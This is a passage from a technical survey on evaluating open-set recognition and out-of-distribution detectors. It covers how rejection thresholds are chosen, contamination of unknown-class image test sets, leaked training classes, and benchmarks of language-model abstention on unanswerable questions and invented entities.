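| 21K-P Hard | Textures | 93% | 88% | 76.4% | 75.6% |
| 21K-P Hard | NINCO | 87% | 83% | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| 21K-P Easy | Textures | 94% | 88% | 81.3% | 74.6% |
| 21K-P Easy | 21K-P Hard | 77% | 73% | 63.4% | 67.3% |

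PostMax's lead in AUROC on Textures was about the same in both experiments, but its lead in operational accuracy was less than one point in the first and almost seven points in the second. On 21K-P Hard, PostMax had a higher AUROC but lower operational accuracy at the chosen threshold. The same happened with the other network.

An easy surrogate set probably explains part of that loss, because a threshold that separates easy unknowns from knowns can be too low for hard ones. But the share of unknowns also rose, from 50,000 of 100,000 pictures in the threshold-setting data to about 49,000 of 59,000 in the test. If the weight followed those counts, as in most of the experiments, a system that rejected every picture would have scored 83%, more than any of the five methods. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of easy surrogates from that of misestimating how common unknowns are.

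### Later uses of the measure

Some later work on open-set recognition has adopted the measure. *COSTARR* (2025) uses it as its main measure because it takes the choice of threshold into account. *SmoothOperator* instead reports AUROC, closed-set accuracy and OSCR in its main results, although it already uses images from other datasets as validation unknowns to tune its training method.

*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* weights knowns and unknowns equally in its evaluation, so a large unknown set can't dominate the result. It found that when the auxiliary unknowns resemble the known classes, outlier exposure and the Objectosphere loss can keep a high AUROC on ImageNet while their operational accuracy falls. Both methods push auxiliary unknowns towards short feature vectors, and known classes that resemble those unknowns get short vectors too.

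In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the known classes were handwritten digits, and the auxiliary unknowns included characters that look much like a 1 or a 9. At the chosen threshold, networks trained with these two methods accepted and correctly classified between 58% and 89% of the 1s, depending on the method and the score, compared with more than 96% for digits other than 1 and 9. AUROC pools all the known samples, so it can be high even when the system often rejects one known class.

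*Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) also measured operational accuracy for text classifiers, using thresholds chosen on a validation set. The top softmax probability, the maximum logit and COSTARR's score all had an accuracy of 30% to 32%. They differed more when the threshold moved. Accuracy with the softmax score dropped sharply above a threshold of 0.2, while accuracy with COSTARR's score held up until 0.5 or 0.6 and accuracy with the maximum logit barely changed between 0 and 1.

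A score with a wide range of good thresholds would be useful to an operator who can't find the best one. But the width of this range depends on the score's units. Logits aren't limited to values between 0 and 1, so moving a logit threshold by a given amount may change few decisions. A fairer comparison would move each score's threshold until the share of known samples accepted changes by the same amount.

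### Four kinds of threshold-setting data

Cruz and colleagues always include unknowns when they set a threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether such samples help at all. They studied monitors, which decide whether to reject a network's predictions, and compared four sets of data for choosing the threshold:

| Threshold-setting data | What the developer is assumed to have |
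|---|---|
| Known data only | No examples of any threat |
| Known data and the target threat | Examples of the threat used in the test |
| Known data and other threats | Examples of different threats only |
| Known data, the target threat and other threats | Examples of everything |

The experiments covered three known datasets, two networks and four scores, including the top softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance. Each known dataset had nine threats: three datasets of new classes, three alterations such as blurring, and three adversarial attacks. Each threat was the target in turn, with the remaining eight as the other threats. This gave 216 comparisons of the four sets.

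As in the tests by Jaeger and colleagues, the monitor was meant to reject wrong predictions. A developer can therefore search for a good threshold using only data from known classes, with the network's mistakes on that data as the examples to reject.

Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds by F1, but in 116 of 864 runs this produced a monitor that rejected everything. They then tried two alternatives. One repeated the rarer kind of sample until correct and wrong predictions were roughly balanced. The other used the geometric mean of two rates:

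$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of wrong predictions rejected} \times \text{share of correct predictions accepted}}$$

A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero, because the second rate is zero. Neither rate depends on how common mistakes are.

Examples of the target threat gave the best thresholds. Examples of other threats gave better thresholds than known data alone when the developer balanced the samples and used F1, but worse ones when the developer used the g-mean. When Dang and colleagues compared the better version of each of these two approaches, known data with the g-mean did better on one of the two test measures and did not differ significantly on the other. They conclude that a developer who doesn't know which threats to expect should use known data alone.

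Adding the other threats also reduced the benefit of including the target, and once the data contained all eight others, including the target made no significant difference. In one case that Dang and colleagues examined closely, the mixture of threats spread the scores of both correct and wrong predictions so widely that neither method of choosing a threshold found a good one.

This evidence is weaker for unknown classes than for threats in general. Only three of the nine threats were new classes, and the published comparison pools all nine. When house numbers were the target, the other eight threats were two datasets of new classes and six sets of altered or attacked pictures. A developer who chose the threshold using only new classes might get a better one. Dang and colleagues suggest testing narrower groups of threats.

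They also found that the common practice of setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions did worse than choosing it by g-mean, on both F1 and g-mean itself, even when only known data were available. It accepted more of the correct predictions, as intended, so an operator who mainly wants few false alarms could still prefer it.

### A threshold that meets its target and misses the unknowns

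Quantile thresholds and conformal p-values limit how often known inputs are rejected, but not how often unknown ones are accepted. A malware study shows how many unknowns can get through. In *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sort malicious programs into families using graphs of each program's function calls. They withheld five families, one at a time, and trained three networks for each. Their main detector measures how far a program's features lie from the nearest known family, with a threshold set to accept 95% of validation programs from known families.

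On new programs from the known families, the detector accepted 94.93%, almost exactly the target. But it rejected only 4.48% of programs from the withheld families, slightly less than the 5.07% of known programs it rejected. In the example with 10,000 inputs and 100 unknowns, a detector with these rates would raise about 502 false alarms and catch four or five unknowns.

No other threshold would have made the detector useful. To catch 95% of the unknown programs, it would have had to reject 91.60% of the known ones. Zhu and colleagues call this figure FPR95 and, like Zhang and colleagues, treat unknowns as the positive class. Most of the unknowns the detector accepted were far from the threshold, so a small adjustment would have caught few of them.

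The AUROC was only 53%, so the developer could have seen the problem from it in this case, but only with unknown programs to calculate it on. Predictive entropy had a higher AUROC, 61%, but a threshold that caught 95% of unknowns still rejected 71% of knowns. The study doesn't show that malware detectors usually fail this badly, because its classifier was weak, with an average F1 of about 0.25 on known families, and it covers only five withheld families and one type of network.

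Zhu and colleagues suggest using some families as unknowns during development and keeping others for the final test. In their experiment, the development unknowns could have revealed the failure before deployment, but changing the threshold couldn't have fixed it.

### Reused validation data in dialogue systems

A threshold can also fail because of the known samples used to set it. In *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) tested chatbots that sort requests by what the user wants and should flag requests that fit none of the listed categories. On seven datasets, they chose the threshold that maximized the sum of accuracy on known validation requests and the share of unknown requests caught. In their first experiments, they followed the common practice of also tuning the classifier on those same known requests.

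Their remedy was to set aside a random third of the known validation requests, keep it out of the tuning and use it only to choose the threshold. These are the results for customer questions to a bank, with F1 averaged over all classes, including "unknown":

| Score | AUROC with reused requests | F1 with reused requests | F1 with requests set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 90.6% | 78.3% | 77.8% |
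| Energy | 92.3% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 94.2% | 57.8% | 80.1% |
| Cosine similarity | 93.5% | 7.3% | 80.0% |

Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 93.5% and an F1 of 7.3% on the same test requests. Its overall accuracy was 52.5%, hardly better than the 51% from flagging every request. Setting requests aside raised its F1 to 80% and left its AUROC almost unchanged. The two scores computed from logits had already transferred well and did not improve.

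Khosla and Gangadharaiah suspect that the classifier had slightly overfitted to the requests used for tuning, so these requests looked more familiar than new ones and the threshold was too strict. For cosine similarity, the cause may be simpler. This score is a request's highest similarity to any validation request, so a validation request compared with the whole set would match itself perfectly. That would explain why the score separated known from unknown validation requests with an AUROC of 100% on every dataset. The remedy works in either case.

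### Thresholds that operators reset

A threshold chosen with fresh data can still go out of date. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) calls a fixed score threshold brittle for face recognition because the best value changes with the matching software and the population. Operators therefore have to derive it again for each deployment.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, reset the threshold every month in a replay of Android apps from 2022 to 2024, aiming to send about 400 uncertain apps a month to analysts. At the start of each month, they set the threshold at the 2,400th-highest uncertainty score from the previous six months, which would have flagged an average of 400 apps a month over that period. This method requires no labels, and it kept the monthly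 number of flagged apps closer to 400 than a fixed threshold did.

Although the number of rejections stayed steady, most of the classifiers had a lower F1 on the apps that the system accepted than on all apps without rejection. The test is also only indirect evidence about unknown classes, because it covers two known classes, malicious and harmless apps, that change over time. If unknowns became more common, a quota would still hold rejections near 400 once the six-month window reflected the increase, and many of the additional unknowns could be accepted.

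### When auxiliary unknowns improve a threshold

Surrogate unknowns are most useful for setting a threshold when their scores resemble those of the unknowns the system will meet. Cruz and colleagues write that harder surrogates generally lead to better performance. In their PostMax results, however, the easy surrogate set gave higher operational accuracy than the hard one in 11 of 12 comparisons, across six collections of unknowns and two networks. The known pictures also differed, so the surrogates may not explain the whole gap. But all six collections were easier to detect than 21K-P Hard, so it makes sense that a threshold fitted to easy unknowns suited them.

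A threshold set with surrogates that are too easy tends to let harder unknowns through, while one set with surrogates that are too hard rejects known samples for little benefit. A developer who expects unknowns that closely resemble the known classes should set the threshold with similar surrogates. Mixing in every available kind of unknown is also risky, because it diluted the relevant examples in the experiments of Dang and colleagues.

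Surrogates should be weighted by the expected share of unknown inputs, not by their number in the validation set. A developer may have 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown validation pictures but expect only 1% of inputs to be unknown. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.99 corrects for the difference without discarding any pictures, because CCR and FPR are separate rates. If the developer can't estimate the share, repeating the calculation for 1%, 10% and 50% will show how much the best threshold depends on it.

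A developer with several auxiliary datasets can also test a threshold by leaving them out one at a time, as in Lee and Kang's hold-out protocol. If the system accepts 15% of one omitted dataset and 60% of another, the developer should report both figures, because the average, 37.5%, is far from both.

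## Whether the test classes are really unknown to the model

If a detector accepts 60% of the pictures in a dataset of supposedly unknown classes, the problem may be the dataset rather than the detector, because some of the pictures may show known classes and accepting those is correct. A low acceptance rate can also be misleading. The detector may have responded to differences in the camera or cropping instead of the new class, or the network may have learned the class in earlier training.

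### Known objects in sets labelled unknown

A test set of unknown classes is contaminated if it contains objects from known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random pictures from each of the unknown-class test sets usually used with ImageNet-1K. They counted a picture as unknown only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and they left out unclear cases. In three of the sets, more than half of the pictures contained a known object.

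Some of these errors come from overlapping class names. Places, a set of scenes, has a hayfield class, and hay is an ImageNet class. The largest group in Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi, largely matches the ImageNet class "mushroom". Other errors don't show up when class lists are compared. The "striped" class in Textures contains many zebras, and pictures of table knives often include a plate. In ImageNet-O, the filter meant to keep the classifier's confident mistakes also keeps pictures on which the classifier was right.

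Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures labelled unknown, but 600 of them contain a known object, roughly the share in Places. A good detector accepts as known 95% of those 600 and 10% of the 400 real unknowns, or 570 + 40 = 610 pictures. Its measured false positive rate is therefore 61%, while its true rate is 10%. A weaker detector accepts only half of the 600 and 20% of the real unknowns, or 300 + 80 = 380 pictures. Its measured rate is 38%, so it looks better than the good detector even though it makes twice as many real errors.

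Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured the effect on EVA02-L, a large image network. They compared each full test set with the pictures left after Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned their sample of 400. The FPR95 figures below are for the best of 21 detectors, chosen separately for each entry.

| Test set | Pictures with a known object | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
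|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Cleaning lowered the average over all 11 sets compared from 22.6% to 12.2%, a large change but smaller than the one in the example. The Species figures imply that the network accepted only about 60% of the pictures with known objects, not 95%. Many of those objects may be small or partly hidden, and the pictures may differ in style from ImageNet's.

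Contamination also affects results described earlier. OpenOOD tests detectors on SSB-hard, and Cruz and colleagues used its pictures to set thresholds. If about 40% of those pictures contain known objects, the thresholds were chosen partly for rejecting known objects.

An operator who wants a label for a picture's main subject could object that the definition is too strict. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a picture of an empty desert road with a pole beside it, which a vision transformer confidently labelled as a pole. They count the answer as correct because pole is a known class, but the operator might prefer the system to set the picture aside. This objection applies to background objects but not to mushrooms in Species, which are known objects on any definition.

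Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid both kinds of error. They inspected every picture themselves, with a network's five most likely ImageNet classes displayed as a reminder, and removed any that were ambiguous. NINCO has 64 classes, some of which are still very hard to reject. Their best detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which networks confuse with bagels.

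### Object detectors and people in the background

Benchmarks for object detectors have a similar problem. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the standard benchmark, in which a detector learns either 20 everyday categories from the Pascal VOC dataset or the objects in BDD100k, a set of driving scenes. The pictures used as unknowns come from COCO and Open Images. The benchmark assumes that these pictures contain no known objects, so it counts every box the detector draws on them as a mistake.

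Montoya and colleagues found people in these pictures, some of them unlabelled, and dining tables in pictures whose labels list only the spoons, glasses and food. Both "person" and "dining table" are known categories. A detector that correctly finds the person or the table gets a lower AUROC unless it rejects the correct box as uncertain.

The same benchmark also leaves out some failures. In one combination of known and unknown sets, the detector drew no box on 59% of the unknown pictures. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the boxes, so these pictures had no effect on the result. Suppose 100 pictures each contain one camel, and the detector draws a single wrong box on 41 of them. If the uncertainty score flags 39 of those boxes, it catches 95% of the wrong boxes but at most 39 of the 100 camels, and fewer if any flagged box is around something else.

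Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping pictures, first automatically and then by hand. They divided the unknowns for Pascal VOC into near and far sets, and called the sets for BDD100k "farther". The near objects include foxes and zebras, which resemble the known dogs and horses. They also added measures that use the labelled positions of the unknown objects, including the share of these objects that the detector labels as a known class. Detectors found near objects more easily than far ones but also mistook them for known objects more often.

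### Unknowns from inside ImageNet

A test set that contains no known classes can still be easy because its pictures come from a different source than the training pictures. More than half of NINCO's classes come from Species, whose pictures come from the nature-observation site iNaturalist, while ImageNet's came from web searches. A detector might reject a NINCO picture partly because it looks like an iNaturalist photograph. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut by taking unknowns from ImageNet's own validation set, where some pictures are labeled with a known class but show something else.

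They started from ReImageNet, a project that had relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 of them without a known class. Two annotators judged each picture independently, using five kinds of evidence:

- a description from GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest
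- the known classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

If the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they classified the picture only if all three agreed. To accept a picture as unknown, they had to name what it showed. They accepted 655 pictures, covering 522 classes. They found a known object in another 962 and left 980 as ambiguous.

It is hard to establish that a picture is unknown. The ReImageNet annotators had chosen "no ImageNet class" rather than "uncertain" for 474 of the candidates, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found a known object in 197 of them. A test set built directly from those 474 pictures would have been at least 42% contaminated, about as much as SSB-hard.

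EVA02-L did far worse on the 655 accepted pictures in Fi-ImageNet-1k than on NINCO. With the same detector, a version of the Mahalanobis distance, its FPR95 was 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 16.9% on NINCO. The best AUROCs were 84.2% and 96.7%, respectively. No combination of network and detector in the study had an FPR95 below 51% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

The shared source is not the only possible reason for the gap. ImageNet's makers had people check that each picture matched its label, so someone had already mistaken each of the 655 for a known class. One picture labelled "weasel", for example, shows a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel. A random sample of unknown objects would contain far fewer pictures that people mistake for a known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the test hard, but it also means that the set differs from NINCO in both its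 source and its share of such lookalikes.

Their own results suggest that how pictures are selected matters more than where they come from. ImageNet-OOD contains 31,802 pictures from the larger ImageNet collection, checked for known objects. EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 18.8% on it, only about two points more than on NINCO. The gap should be much larger if NINCO were easy mainly because its pictures come from elsewhere. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two sets contain different classes and the larger collection may differ slightly from the validation set.

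Close relatives of known classes explain only part of the difficulty. The annotators marked 358 of the 655 pictures as close relatives, like the tayra. The other 297, which include a cloudy sky labelled "wool", also fooled people, although their classes have little in common with the labels. Eight vision-language models using one standard score had an average FPR95 of 83% on the close relatives, 76% on the rest and 61% on NINCO.

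The small size of the set doesn't explain the gap either. With 655 pictures, the 95% margin of error is less than four points, and the gap is 48 points. The pictures also contain enough information to tell them apart from known classes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave one vision-language model the names of the correct classes, its FPR95 fell to 6%, although a developer wouldn't have those names in advance.

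The 65% is therefore best read as a failure rate on unknowns that people also mistake for known classes. The 655 pictures are only 1.3% of the validation set, and an operator whose unknowns are mostly easier to tell apart from the known classes should expect a lower rate.

A developer can measure the effect of source by also testing the detector on known classes from the same source as the unknowns. The mushrooms that make Species unsuitable as a set of unknowns could serve as this control, because they are iNaturalist photographs of a known class. If a detector accepts 95% of ImageNet's mushrooms but only 60% of those from iNaturalist, some of its success at rejecting other iNaturalist pictures probably comes from their source.

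### A trained class labelled as unknown

Evaluators can also mistakenly use a class that the network has learned as an unknown class. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found such a case while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector compares how a network responds to a document when parts of it are switched off. The detector had an AUROC of 33% on memos, which the benchmark labelled unknown. But the network had trained on memos, and the detector had used them to learn what known documents look like.

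A detector that treats memos like an average known class would have an AUROC of about 50%. The lower figure means that it found memos more typical than the other known documents. Balachandran then removed memos from the training data and retrained the network:

| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Balachandran's detector | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5% | 93.7% |
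| Distance to the nearest training samples | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier with labelled examples of both groups | 100% | 98.5% |

The last row suggested a test for leaked classes. A network that has learned to recognise memos gives them distinctive features, so a classifier trained on labelled examples can separate them almost perfectly, while a detector without those labels still scores them as familiar. Balachandran flags an unknown class as suspect if the labelled classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and that of the better of the two distance-based detectors is below 65%. The test doesn't require retraining the network.

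In a check with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test flagged 18 of 20 leaked classes or groups of classes and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean sets. It missed cats on both CIFAR-10 networks, apparently because cats' features are unusual even for a known class. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unknown set, a pair that is hard to separate even without a leak. The 52 cases used only four networks, so the error rates could be quite different on other networks. The test isn't decisive even for the memos, which it flagged in only two of five runs when Balachandran applied it to the network's ordinary features.

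Refitting the detector without the suspect class gives stronger evidence. In the 20 leaked cases, refitting raised the AUROC from 25–78% to 81–100%. But the network has still learned the class, so only retraining the network without it shows how well the detector would handle the class if it were new.

Balachandran also applied the test to 24 standard pairs of known and unknown image datasets. The test flagged only one, the CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unknown set, which is the same hard pair as before. Evaluators who use a second dataset as the unknown set rarely make this mistake, because they don't fit the detector on it.

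### Classes seen in pretraining

Exposure to a test class is harder to notice when it happens during pretraining. Many image networks first learn from a large general collection of images and then from the known classes. The detector treats only the known classes as familiar, so a class seen only in pretraining doesn't produce the low AUROC that revealed the problem with the memos. Pretraining may even make the class easier to reject, because the network has already learned features that distinguish it.

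Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, give the risk that a model already knows the test classes as one reason for building a new dataset. They note that ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, which developers often use for pretraining, so a network may already have seen similar pictures. Collections of birds, cars and aircraft are too small to train a network well from scratch, so researchers usually start with one pretrained on ImageNet. The paper also criticizes contamination and the small size of NINCO.

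The researchers collected their own pictures with an industrial sorting machine. Objects such as grains, nuts and pieces of glass slide down a chute and fall past a camera, in front of a blue background. They ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine between runs and photographed each object once. The dataset has more than 3.1 million pictures in 444 classes, 387 of them food. In one task, the known classes are 12 kinds of wheat. The near unknowns are other foods, the far unknowns are non-food objects such as stones, and the "extreme" unknowns come from public datasets such as ImageNet.

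Unlike the extreme unknowns, the near and far ones share the camera and background of the known pictures, so a detector can't recognise them by source. The best of 22 detectors, GRAM, which uses features from several layers of the network, had an average FPR95 of 36% on near unknowns, 20% on far ones and 0% on extreme ones. A detector that reacts to source could produce this pattern, but so could one that reacts to content, because the extreme pictures also show very different things. On a task with seven almond-related classes, GRAM accepted 91% of the wood pellets, which a person could easily tell from almonds.

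Krumpl and colleagues don't measure how much pretraining inflates results on other benchmarks, and the evidence that it helps more with the classes it includes is weak. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K didn't help substantially more with NINCO classes that overlap with that collection than with the others. The Galápagos fur seals show how exposure to a class in pretraining can fail to help. A vision transformer with the ImageNet-21K classes as its outputs recognised 92% of them as fur seals. But the detector that accepted 98% of them as known used a vision transformer pretrained on the same collection and then trained on the 1,000 known classes.

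Whether exposure during pretraining spoils a test also depends on what the test is used to show. A deployed pretrained network will often encounter ordinary objects that appeared in its pretraining data, so a test with such objects is realistic. The test is weaker evidence of how the network will handle objects that nobody had photographed when the developer collected that data.

### Questions without an answer

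Language models have no fixed list of classes, and their training text covers so many subjects that evaluators can rarely be sure a real topic is new to them. Some evaluators instead ask questions that have no definite answer and check whether the model abstains, for example by saying that it doesn't know or by pointing out what is missing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combine 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and group them into six scenarios. The examples here are illustrations:

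| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Is there life in other galaxies? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | Who won an election held after the model's training? |
| Subjective | What is the best colour for a kitchen? |
| Underspecified context | A baker sells some of her 12 loaves. How many are left? |
| Underspecified intent | How tall is Jordan? |

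Only the stale questions depend on what a particular model has learned, and a later model may be able to answer them. The others test whether a model detects a problem with the question rather than a gap in its own knowledge.

Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in problems from existing benchmarks. For example, "A baker has 12 loaves and sells 5. How many are left?" becomes "How many are left?" They also kept the original problems, so a model that always abstains would fail on the original in each pair. A second language model classified whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

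The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on one set of medical questions. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often invented the missing context. The systems tested include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the results don't describe models of late 2026.

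The original problems are public, so a model that has memorised one could supply the numbers that were deleted with the context. The judge would count its answer as a failure to abstain, even if the model had correctly identified the original problem.

A model that fails to abstain may still have a useful uncertainty signal. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but often don't abstain on the unsolvable ones. A test that scores only the reply would miss that signal.

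### Invented entities

A question about something that doesn't exist is closer to a picture of an unknown class. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, generated 62,411 invented terms and names in three steps:

1. They recombined parts of real expressions. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". For names, they joined a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner".
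2. They searched for each result in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with four styles of capitalisation. They discarded anything that appeared even once.
3. They asked models about the remaining expressions, either directly ("Does the term exist?") or in a way that assumes it does ("What does it mean?").

Any response that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination. Across six widely used open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the hallucination rate averaged 16.2% on questions about whether the thing exists and 33.4% on questions about what it means. Gemma 3 had an overall rate of 73.3%, while Llama 3.1 had 7.3%.

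The search is a better check than an evaluator's memory, but it only covers exact wording in one collection. Jung and Gonen also tested OLMo, a model pretrained on Dolma itself, so for that model they know the expressions did not appear in the pretraining text. The developers of the other models may have used text that isn't in Dolma.

An expression can also be new and still have a clear meaning. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", which combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a model might reasonably explain it as a skin reaction to the drug. The benchmark would count that as a hallucination, much as a contaminated image set counts a correctly recognised zebra as an error. The meaning of "entermolecule chemistry" is harder to infer, and separate results for the two kinds of term would show how much this problem matters.

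A low hallucination rate can also come from general caution. Jung and Gonen found that models that often abstain on invented concepts also tend to abstain relatively often on real ones. As with an image detector, an evaluator needs the rates for both invented and real concepts. A model that abstains on 93% of invented terms is much less useful if it also abstains on half of the real ones.

The wording of a question can reveal that it belongs to the unknown class, just as a photograph's style can. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for this by pairing a real factual question with a copy in which only the main named entity is changed, to a fictional one of the same type. For example, a question about when a real museum opened is paired with the same question about a fictional museum. If a model answers the first and abstains on the second, the difference must come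 from the name. The model could still be reacting to a name that sounds odd, so evaluators should also check that the fictional names are as plausible as the real ones. In Jung and Gonen's check, two people rated the fictional names about as plausible as rare real ones but significantly less specific.

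## How the choice of unknown classes changes which method wins

Even after an evaluator removes every known object from a test set, the choice of unknown classes can change which detector scores higher. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 95% on house numbers and detector B has 90%. On unknowns that look more like the known classes, A might fall to 80% and B to 75%, which leaves A ahead. But if A falls to 70% and B only to 78%, B is better on these closer unknowns even though A is better on house numbers.

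Changing the unknown classes counts against a claim that one method has better uncertainty than another only if it reverses their ranking. A drop shared by both methods still matters to an operator, who needs to know how many unknowns the model will fail to detect. Papers that show results falling on more realistic unknowns often don't distinguish a shared drop from a change in ranking.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

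Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, built a benchmark that grades unknown classes by difficulty. They objected to tests with airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks as the known classes and bees and porcupines among the unknowns. The known and unknown classes in such tests differ in so many ways that nobody can tell whether a detector reacts to the new object or to something incidental in the picture.

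The Semantic Shift Benchmark has four parts. The ImageNet part treats the 1,000 usual classes as known and ranks the classes in a larger version of ImageNet by their total distance to all 1,000 in the WordNet tree. It uses this ranking to pick 1,000 "easy" and 1,000 "hard" unknown classes. Using WordNet distance conflicts with Palechor's criticism, mentioned earlier, that the split uses only visual similarity. The total can mislead, because a new kind of teapot could be very close to a known teapot and still have a large total if it is far from all the known animals.

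The other three parts use birds, cars and aircraft, and the classes in each part are all variants of one kind of thing. The bird pictures come with labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues computed how often each attribute occurs in each species and ranked the unknown species by their similarity to the known ones. They also started from a network trained without labels on pictures of places, rather than one trained on ImageNet, because ImageNet contains many of the same classes.

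They compared two methods. One is the maximum logit of an ordinary classifier. The other, ARPL, learns a point for each class that represents everything outside it, and treats an input far from one of these points as familiar. These are the AUROCs:

| Known classes | Maximum logit, easy | ARPL, easy | Maximum logit, hard | ARPL, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
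| Aircraft | 90.7% | 87.0% | 82.3% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 79.3% | 72.8% | 74.0% |

Harder unknowns lowered every figure by at least five points but didn't change the order of the methods in any of the three rows. The order did change with the known classes, with ARPL slightly ahead on ImageNet. But the maximum logit was still slightly ahead on ImageNet when measured by OSCR, which also requires the right label, so ImageNet doesn't clearly favour either method.

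Similarity also mattered far more than the number of unknown classes. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points, which is further evidence against using openness to describe difficulty.

### Better classifiers and better detectors

The same paper gives another reason to distrust published rankings. On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, the published AUROC was 57.7% for the top softmax probability and 78.2% for a version of ARPL that also trains on generated samples. Vaze and colleagues then trained both for longer, with more varied alterations of the training images and other standard improvements. The softmax baseline rose to 82.7% and ARPL to 82.5%, which closed the 20-point gap without any change to the unknown classes.

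They attribute this to a link between closed-set accuracy and the detection of unknowns. Across three methods and the usual small datasets, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. The datasets probably account for some of that correlation, because handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from other digits. Comparing different networks on ImageNet avoids this problem, and the correlation there was 0.88 for hard unknowns and 0.63 for easy ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99.

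The theoretical argument is that more accurate classifiers should also be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. The inference from calibration to detection is weak, because calibration on known classes doesn't determine what a network does with unknown ones. The measured link between accuracy and detection is still a good reason to ask whether a new detector beats an equally accurate classifier with a simple score.

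### Three levels of similarity in ImageNet

Palechor varied the auxiliary unknowns as well as the test unknowns. Three protocols, all built from ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the help of WordNet, assign the classes as follows:

| Protocol | Known classes | Auxiliary unknowns | Test unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dogs | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 foods, vehicles and devices |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 four-legged animals, including eight toy dog breeds |
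| P3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

In P3, groups such as dogs, birds and furniture are split among the known, auxiliary and test-only classes. For example, the Chihuahua is known, the Japanese spaniel is auxiliary and the Pekinese appears only in the test. Unknowns should therefore be easiest to reject in P1 and hardest to reject in P3. Telling the known classes apart is harder in P1, where they are all dogs.

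Bisgin and colleagues trained networks in three ways on each protocol: with known classes only, with an extra output for auxiliary unknowns, and with the entropic open-set loss. They combined each with five scores, for a total of 15 methods. One of the five, PROSER, fine-tunes the network with mixtures of known samples as stand-ins for unknowns. For the networks trained only on known classes, the table shows correct classification rates at a threshold that accepts 10% of the test unknowns. Higher rates are better.

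| Score | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 65.6% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
| OpenMax | 61.6% | 41.6% | 54.6% |
| Extreme value machine | 58.9% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| PROSER | 58.5% | 47.4% | 51.8% |
| Top softmax probability | 55.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% |

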